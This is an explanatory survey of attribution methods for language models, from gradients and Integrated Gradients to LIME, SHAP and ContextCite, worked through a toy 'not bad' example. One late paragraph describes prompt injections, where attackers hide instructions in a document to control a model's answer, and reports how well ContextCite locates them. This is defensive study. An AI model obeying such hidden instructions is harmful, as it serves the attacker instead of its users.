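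Gradient times input is easier to interpret because it estimates how far the output would fall if a zero vector replaced the word. Setting δ = −e in the approximation moves the word's vector to zero, which gives an estimated fall of g · e. This estimates the leave-one-out score with less computation, but it can be poor because the approximation holds for small shifts and this one removes the whole vector.

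Lopardo and colleagues also derived the exact gradient for a transformer with one layer of attention. For each attention head, one part of the gradient gives the effect of changing what the word passes on, and the other gives the effect of changing how much attention the word receives. Both parts are proportional to the word's attention weight, so gradients and attention weights are partly correlated in this model. But the gradient also includes the final layer's weights, which can make a word with high attention count against the prediction. Attention weights can't show this because they leave out the final layer and are never negative.

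### When a decisive word has no slope

A word can be decisive and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is therefore zero, even though x is the only input and so must account for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

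Redundant words can cause saturation in text. Suppose a classifier's score is min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if "superb" is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for "wonderful". With both words present, the sum is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives two zeros, because removing either word leaves the score at 1.

The sigmoid saturates too. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A small slope shrinks the gradients for all the words in a text by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. Taking the gradient of the logit instead removes this factor, but doesn't help with flat regions deeper in the network.

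### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, measures slopes all the way from an "empty" input, the baseline, to the real one. Call the baseline x′ and the real input x. The points between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output F changes along this line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

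Each term of the sum belongs to one input number. Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change on the left and each input's share of it on the right:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first equation is the completeness identity, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In a language model, each i indexes one entry of one word's vector, so a word's attribution is the sum of its entries' attributions.

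The method handles the saturated example well. As it gradually adds both words, starting from neither, the score min(1, a + b) has a slope of 1 for each word until both are half present, then a slope of 0. "Superb" and "wonderful" therefore get 0.5 each, which adds up to the full score of 1.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5 percent of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to that value, so if they don't, more points are needed. Completeness assumes a reasonably smooth function, and Nguyen found it unreliable in a mixture-of-experts model, which switches between groups of weights along the path.

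They also applied the method to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the attributions made sense. For example, "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the name "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question, which looks like an accident of the training data.

### Two answers for the same sentence

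To apply gradients to the toy model, let n and b be the presence of "not" and "bad", and allow them to take any value from 0 to 1. The score is then

s = −n − 2b + 4nb

The slope for "not" is −1 + 4b and the slope for "bad" is −2 + 4n. In "The plot is not bad", both words are fully present, so the gradient is (3, 2). These are also the leave-one-out scores, because the model's score changes linearly when only one of the words fades.

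For Integrated Gradients, take the text without either word as the baseline. On the path, n and b both equal α:

"not": ∫₀¹ (−1 + 4α) dα = −1 + 2 = 1

"bad": ∫₀¹ (−2 + 4α) dα = −2 + 2 = 0

The attributions (1, 0) add up to the score of 1, as completeness requires. An average over four points, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, would give 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 instead of 1. An average over 100 points gives 1.02 and 0.02.

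Both (3, 2) and (1, 0) are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient, (3, 2), describes how the score would change if one word faded from the sentence as it stands. Integrated Gradients, (1, 0), divides the difference in score between the sentence and the baseline among the words. On its own "bad" lowers the score by two points, but its half of the +4 interaction adds two, leaving zero. A heat map of the Integrated Gradients values would therefore leave "bad" blank, even though deleting that word makes the prediction negative. The gradient is more useful here for finding which edit would change the prediction, while Integrated Gradients is the one that accounts for the total score. Neither pair shows that the two words interact, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves interactions unexplained.

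The equal split of the interaction comes from the straight path. If "not" appears fully before "bad" begins to appear, the attributions are (−1, 2); in the opposite order, they are (3, −2). Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which path is right.

The argument for the straight path relies on axioms, which are properties that a good attribution should have. One axiom, linearity, requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Another, symmetry, requires that two inputs with identical roles and identical values get the same attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They used axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an explanation method from those of the model or the altered inputs.

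*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness proofs like this one hold only once the class of methods and the path are fixed in advance. A method that averages over every order of adding the inputs also treats symmetrical inputs alike. It agrees with Integrated Gradients on the toy model, since the average of (−1, 2) and (3, −2) is (1, 0), but not in general. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over orders gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

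### What is an empty text?

Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline. The toy model gives a different result for each of these:

| Baseline | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The plot is bad | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The plot is not | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A word that is the same in the text and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. The second row explains why the review scored higher than "The plot is bad", and "bad" can't be part of that explanation because both texts contain it. The baseline determines which comparison the attributions explain, so a heat map is incomplete unless it is labelled with its baseline.

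For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, which is a valid but empty input. For text, they recommend replacing every word's vector with zeros, even though no real text produces that input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output.

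*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes the mask token as the baseline instead, for models that have one, because they learned during pretraining to treat it as a gap in a sentence. This seems a better choice for models such as BERT, but a text of only mask tokens is still out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on whole sentences.

Another difficulty is that the intermediate points along the path are out of distribution, as sentences with deleted words can be. The point halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "bad" doesn't correspond to any word, and nothing like it appeared in the model's training data. Yet the model's slope there counts as much as its slope at the real sentence.

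*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points are actual words, and reports better results than the original method on several language models and datasets. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* objects that replacing every word in a sentence can make it mean something quite different. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) uses a curved path that stays close to real words, and it beat existing methods on nearly all of the paper's measures for sentiment and question answering.

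Those measures included comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which don't show that the new path divides the score more correctly. As the two staircase paths in the toy model showed, paths made of real texts can disagree completely.

### Averaging over noise

Gradients can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes heat maps look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the attribution, repeats this N times and averages:

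SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₖ E(x + noiseₖ)

E can be any gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients. The noise comes from a normal distribution. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the inventors got the sharpest image maps when the noise's standard deviation was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

The random draws make SmoothGrad a source of explainer randomness. In the toy model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 makes the slope for "not" vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, because the slope changes four times as much as b. Averaging 50 copies reduces this to about 0.08, and halving that takes 200 copies. The average remains 3, so SmoothGrad estimates the same quantity as the plain gradient, not the one Integrated Gradients computes. It also doesn't fix saturation. In the example with "superb" and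 "wonderful", noise of this size would almost never bring the sum from 2 to below 1, where the slope is no longer zero.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that the averaging made image maps more visually coherent, which is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of the noisy copies contain impossible pixel values, which introduce further noise into the result. Word vectors have no fixed range, but adding noise to one will almost never produce the vector of a real word.

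### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) kept this condition when it adapted LRP to the transformer. A word's attribution is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its vector.

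Each type of layer needs its own rule. An activation function such as ReLU works on one neuron at a time, so the relevance can pass through unchanged. Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the text, so the relevance has to be divided between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main component, the feed-forward blocks.

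AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an efficient version for transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes its calculation as

relevance = input × modified gradient

The modifications replace the ordinary slopes at the activation functions, attention and normalisation layers with ones that follow the LRP rules. The calculation takes one backward pass, about as much computation as gradient times input, whereas Integrated Gradients needs one pass for each point on its path.

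LRP violates implementation invariance, an axiom that requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this by building two small networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP attributions. Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the other methods that satisfy it.

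Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. The axiom closely resembles the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. Bogaert and colleagues, who use LRP to compare models trained with different seeds, mention the counterargument that two algorithms can reach the same answer in different ways. An explanation of the internal computation should differ between such algorithms. But someone who only wants to know how the words affect the output doesn't need to distinguish algorithms whose outputs are always the same.

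### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first. After each step, they explained the same image again and compared the new explanation with the original one. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and a random one, the explanation can't be showing what the network learned. The researchers also randomised single layers and, in a separate test, compared explanations from models trained on true labels with those from models trained on shuffled labels.

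The plain gradient changed substantially, so it passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at ReLUs during the backward pass, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no model.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird in the input image remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the maps with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. Both methods multiply slopes by the input, so the product still contains the image even if the slopes are random.

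Three replies dispute how much the test proves.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, answered an early version of the work in *A Note about*. They looked at images of handwritten digits, where nearly 80 percent of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution from every network, so any two maps agree on most of the image. Leaving them out reduced the correlation between unsigned maps from nearly 1 to about 0.4, the value that two sets of random slopes multiplied by the same image would give. With signs, the correlation was zero. They say the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, but that this does not make it trustworthy.

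Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failed sanity checks to the choice of task. If a picture contains only a digit, the maps for a trained and a random network may both show the digit, and the trained network's map may be right. They built tasks in which this could not happen, such as classifying pairs of photographs where only one photograph determines the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the check.

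Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise the most damaging objection, that the randomisation test rewards noisy methods. A method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score, because its maps would never resemble one another. They also show that a network with random upper layers keeps part of its old behaviour. If the intact lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the randomised network can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

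The best direct evidence for text comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* by Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021). They randomised a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film-review sentences, with ten trials per layer, and compared Integrated Gradients attributions before and after. The median similarity was close to zero, with or without multiplication by the input. They think text differs from images because the entries of a word vector have no visible pattern to preserve, and because adding the entries' attributions into one number per word lets positive and negative values cancel.

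The most publicised failure of Integrated Gradients does not seem to carry over to text, although the evidence is only ten sentences and one model. Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a method works, given what Binder and colleagues found about noise. The test is more useful for catching failures, such as the one Pham and colleagues found in infilling when they randomised a classifier's last layer.

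### A gradient method for large language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that saturation makes ordinary gradients poorly suited to explaining each token a language model generates. They add the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the gradient changes as the inputs change and may be nonzero even where the gradient is zero.

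HETA gives each earlier token i the score

Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Sᵢ measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to token i's vector. Iᵢ measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change when a mask replaces token i, so it is a form of leave-one-out. Mᵢ is the share of the attention flow that leads from token i to the prediction, and it reduces the score of tokens with little connection to the prediction. The main experiments set both β and γ to 0.5.

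The full Hessian is far too large to compute, so HETA estimates it with random vectors, and the default version approximates further by working in windows of 512 tokens. The formula also uses only the part of the Hessian that relates each token's vector to itself. In the toy model's score, all the curvature is between "not" and "bad", since the slope for each word depends only on the other. If HETA were applied to that score, Sᵢ would be zero for both words, and only the masking term would register them. HETA's scores are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a token from evidence against it.

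Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One measure was Soft-NC, which is related to comprehensiveness and perturbs tokens according to their attributions. On texts where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, compared with 2.05 for the next best method and 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. With Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding scores were 9.9, 1.55 and 0.13.

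They also built 2,000 texts by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that answers a question. A good attribution should put its weight on the science passage. HETA scored 5.10 with Llama, the next best method 3.78 and Integrated Gradients −0.28. These scores are hard to interpret because they must be on a different scale from the one defined. By that definition, the attributions in a text add up to 1 and the score is the weight on relevant tokens minus the weight on the story, so a method without negative attributions could not score above 1.

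HETA's lead on Soft-NC is large, but part of it may come from the bias that Pham and colleagues found towards methods that resemble the test. HETA masks tokens to compute its scores, and Soft-NC perturbs tokens to evaluate them. Removing any of HETA's three components lowered its results, so masking probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The test with the joined passages avoids this bias, but it is closer to a test of plausibility, because its labels mark where the answer is, which may not be what the model used. Those labels came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the abstract refers to human annotations.

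HETA's average results were also steady when the sampling settings and random seeds changed, varying by less than 1 percent with Llama, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 percent for the other methods. Individual explanations could still change a good deal while the average stays steady. HETA needs more time and memory than the other methods, especially on long texts. With the 70-billion-parameter model, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature for only the last six layers.

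## How can a linear model stand in for a network around one text?

A surrogate method runs a network on many altered versions of one text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Unlike gradient methods, it doesn't need access to the network's internals, which companies that sell their models as online services rarely allow.

The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and tested it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labeled 94 percent of the held-out posts correctly. For one post, however, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The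 test accuracy could not have revealed this problem, because the test posts came from the same collection.

### LIME step by step

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the software does with a text of d distinct words:

1. Pick a number s from 1 to d, with equal chances for each.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
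3. Run the classifier on what is left and record y, the probability of the class under study.
4. Repeat these steps, 5,000 times by default.
5. Give each sample a weight π, which is higher for samples that keep more of the text.
6. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples and report its coefficients, usually only the largest.

The linear model sees each sample as a list z of ones and zeros, one per distinct word, where 1 means that the word is still there. A word that occurs ten times therefore gets a single coefficient. The fit chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

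Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part is the weighted error, and the second is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. The default, λ = 1, makes almost no difference with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

The weights depend on the cosine distance between z and the list for the full text, which is all ones. With s words gone, this distance is D = 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

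π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν determines how quickly the weight falls as a sample loses words. At the default of 0.25, a sample that has lost a fifth of its words has a weight of 0.91, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost four fifths has 0.09. A sample's distance from the original text depends only on how many words were deleted, so deleting "not" has the same effect on the distance as deleting "the", even if it changes the meaning more.

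### What the linear fit loses

The toy model shows what happens when the words interact. To keep the sums simple, take only the four versions of the review that differ in "not" and "bad", and weight them equally. The slope for a word is then the average score of the versions that contain it, minus the average score of those that don't:

"not": (1 − 1)/2 − (−2 + 0)/2 = 0 + 1 = 1

"bad": (1 − 2)/2 − (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

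The intercept is −1.

| Text | True score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is not bad | 1 | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 |
| The plot is bad | −2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| The plot is not | −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| The plot is | 0 | −1 |

The surrogate predicts 0 for the text it is supposed to explain, whose true score is 1, and it is also off by one point on each of the other three versions. All of this error comes from the +4 interaction. The closest linear approximation to "+4 if both words are present" is +2 for each word and −1 for the intercept. This changes the words' own effects from −1 and −2 to 1 and 0, the same values that Integrated Gradients gave.

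The surrogate accounts for only a fifth of the variation among the four scores, but its coefficients look no different from those of a perfect fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user. This takes little extra computation, since the samples already exist, and a LIME heat map is hard to interpret without it.

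### What LIME converges to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients converge to a fixed vector that depends only on the model, the text and the settings. Random sampling adds noise around this vector, and a later section covers how much. Their proof also gives a formula for the vector, so they could check whether it makes sense for models that are already understood.

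One such model returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words clearly positive coefficients, the largest for "food", and gave the other words coefficients near zero. The results of 100 runs on a 35-word Yelp review matched the formula.

They also studied linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values, a traditional way to turn a text into numbers. The TF-IDF value of a word is high if the word is frequent in this text but rare in the collection:

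TF-IDF = m × (log((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1)

Here m is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and N_w is the number that contain the word. The software then divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. For such a model,

LIME coefficient ≈ 1.36 × model's coefficient × TF-IDF value

A word's coefficient multiplied by its value is that word's term in the model's sum, as in the film-review classifier, so LIME ranks the words correctly. The factor of 1.36 arises because deleting words reduces the common factor, which raises the values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the result for a very large bandwidth, but it also matched runs at the default bandwidth.

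The results are less reassuring for models with interactions, because the fixed vector then depends on the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

The same thing happens in the toy model. The table gives the coefficients LIME would approach for "The plot is not bad" when any of the five words can be deleted and the output is the score.

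| Bandwidth | "not" | "bad" | Each other word | Prediction for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, so all samples count equally | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 (default) | 1.62 | 0.62 | −0.17 | 0.25 |

"Bad" counts against the prediction in the first row and for it in the second. With a large bandwidth, many of the samples with substantial weight lack "not", and in those "bad" lowers the score by two points. With a smaller bandwidth, most of the weight falls on samples that still contain "not", where "bad" raises the score by two. Each coefficient is a correct average over its own neighbourhood, and the text does not determine how large that neighbourhood should be. "The", "plot" and "is" also get small negative coefficients, although they have no effect on the score. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's theory, these stray values shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d,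 so they matter mainly in short texts.

### Weights from game theory

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted to replace LIME's heuristic weights with ones that follow from three stated properties. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output on the full text, which LIME's surrogate failed to do above. Consistency requires that a word's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present. Missingness requires an absent word to have an attribution of zero.

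They showed that only one set of attributions satisfies all three, the Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the words enter an empty text one at a time, and credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

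S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the model's output when only the listed words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. In the toy model, this average is 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", as the previous section showed.

Kernel SHAP computes these values by regression, as LIME does, but without a penalty and with a different weight for a version that keeps k of the d words:

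π = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) × k × (d − k) ]

For a five-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.2 to each version that keeps one or four words and 0.067 to each that keeps two or three. The weight is infinite for the empty and full texts, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. A nearly empty text gets as much weight as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives the nearly empty text almost none, so Kernel SHAP is local only in that it uses the words of one text.

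In the toy model, Kernel SHAP gives an intercept of 0 and slopes of 1 and 0. It predicts the correct scores for "The plot is not bad" and "The plot is", but is off by two points on each of the other two versions. The total squared error is 8, compared with 4 for the equally weighted fit. Local accuracy makes the intercept and attributions sum to the model's score for the full text, but here it makes the surrogate less accurate overall.

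The choice of weights also matters for redundant evidence. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of Lundberg and Lee's paper, found that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects very differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds that several weightings lead to coefficients already known from other work in mathematics. Suppose a review contains ten words of praise, and a classifier scores it 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each word has a Shapley value of 1/10. If all versions of the review count equally, each word gets 1/512, because it changes the score only when the other nine are gone. Leave-one-out gives each word zero, because the other nine keep the score at 1.

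The exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ versions of the text. The paper *shapr* (2025), which describes software for Shapley values, notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Five words need 32 runs, but 230 distinct words would need about 10⁶⁹. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that, in practice, programs sample a tiny share of the versions and report an estimate, which varies with the random seed. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needs fewer runs than older sampling methods for similar accuracy.

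A Shapley value also depends on what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v as the model's expected output given only the features that are present, and approximate it by treating the features as independent. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the film-review classifier, length contributed 0.7 × 4.19 = 2.9 to the logit. If its average value were 4, its Shapley value would be only 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.13.

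### A rule instead of a linear model

Anchors, a 2018 method from the creators of LIME, replaces the linear fit with a search for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction. When those words stay and the rest of the text changes at random, the prediction must remain the same in nearly every case, typically 95 percent. If several sets qualify, Anchors selects the one that applies to the most texts.

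If we keep "not" in the toy review and delete each of the other words with probability one half, the prediction stays positive only half the time, because a positive prediction also requires "bad". Keeping only "bad" gives the same result. Keeping both guarantees a positive prediction, so the rule is "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the review is positive". This is the first explanation in these examples to show that the two words work together, but it doesn't show that each word alone lowers the score. If either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive prediction, Anchors reports only one of them.

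There is some evidence that both kinds of explanation are more useful than attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues cite a comparison on a recurrent network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Words chosen by LIME and Anchors supported more accurate predictions than those chosen by attention.

### Fluent edits instead of deletions

Most of LIME's samples are broken, out-of-distribution texts. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead has a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write a fluent text for each sample. A list of ones and zeros still determines which words must stay exactly as they are, and the language model replaces the others. The model is told to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 samples and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. An earlier system, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase freely, which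 changes many things at once and makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

They tested the method on BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment, toxic language and grammatical acceptability, with 50 texts per task. Each score below is the chance that a word people marked as important ranks above one they did not, so random rankings would average 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
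| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These results measure plausibility, because they show agreement with human markings, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as a gain in fidelity. The distinction matters especially here because the language model can itself identify words that carry sentiment. The method also masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the researchers refined its instructions using examples of good markings. The scores might therefore partly reflect the language model's own ability to do the task rather than the classifier's behaviour. Deletion tests on the classifier would help to separate the two.

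The LIME scores are also suspicious. If broken sentences made LIME's samples uninformative, as the paper argues, its rankings should be close to random and score near 0.5. LIME instead scored 0.255, so it consistently ranked the marked words low. Reversing its rankings would score 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. This looks more like a problem with signs or settings than with noise. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, whereas Mardaoui and Garreau give 0.25 for text. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is more convincing, but the margins are small for 50 texts.

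The scores also depended on the language model, falling to 0.578 for both sentiment and grammar and to 0.550 for toxicity when GPT-4.1 generated the text. Mihaila and colleagues recommend weighting the samples by a mixture of shared words and similar meaning, but their results don't consistently support this. Shared words alone did better on grammar, and similarity of meaning alone did better on sentiment.

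The instructions also cause a problem for the linear fit. Suppose the language model has to replace "not" in the toy review. It could write "The plot is hardly bad" to preserve the label or "The plot is very bad" to change it. Both samples have the same list of ones and zeros, so the surrogate must predict the same output for both. The coefficient for "not" therefore depends on how strongly the replacements favor each label.

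### Surrogates for generated text

When a model writes text, the explanation often has to identify which parts of a long document led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to do this. It shortens the document by keeping each unit, usually a sentence, with a probability of one half. It then computes the probability that the model would assign to the original statement given only the shortened document. Because the statement stays fixed, computing its probability involves no new random draws.

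ContextCite fits its linear model to the logits of these probabilities, because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1. It weights all samples equally. The fit uses LASSO, a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also reduces computation, because the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a document of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to individual tokens.

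Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini. With 32 samples, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3. ContextCite probably had an advantage over attention and gradients because the tests deleted sentences, just as it does. It had no such advantage over Kernel SHAP, which also works by deletion, but its equal weights still found more influential sentences than the Shapley weights, especially with few samples.

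ContextCite can also find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. It ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama, and in 85 to 90 percent of cases in two small sets of attacks on Phi-3. In one apparent failure, Phi-3 refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire rather than to the attacker's text. Phi-3 also refused without the attack, so the attribution was probably right.

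The linear fit worked less well when the units were individual words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, as with "not" and "bad". Sentences aren't fully independent either. In "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the first sentence changes who "he" refers to. The fit also handles repeated information poorly. If ten sentences state the same fact, deleting a few has almost no effect, so each gets an equal weight close to zero, as in the example with ten words of praise. ContextCite can also miss a source when one generated statement follows from another. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement may get no source, because the model can work out the age from the first.

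Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few samples and checking whether the surrogate predicts them. This test is stricter than measuring the fit on the samples used to build it, and LIME users could do the same.

ContextCite needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text. Its surrogate is a neural network rather than a linear model, trained once for a given language model and task instead of once per text. The surrogate learns to give lower scores, called energies, to matching pairs of prompts and answers than to mismatched ones. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the answer. Once trained, this second network needs no further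 runs of the language model.

They compared it with a version of LIME that removes whole sentences, has the language model write a new answer, and measures how closely that answer matches the original sentence. The task was to write short biographies from lists of facts. They scored the methods by what they call the faithfulness gap, which is how well the model preserves a sentence's content when given only the selected facts, minus how well it does so when given only the others.

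| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME was slightly more faithful on both models. This is unsurprising because LIME is fitted to the model's outputs when sentences are removed, while the new surrogate learns mainly from which sentences occur together. The new surrogate could therefore select a fact that is related to the answer but did not influence it.

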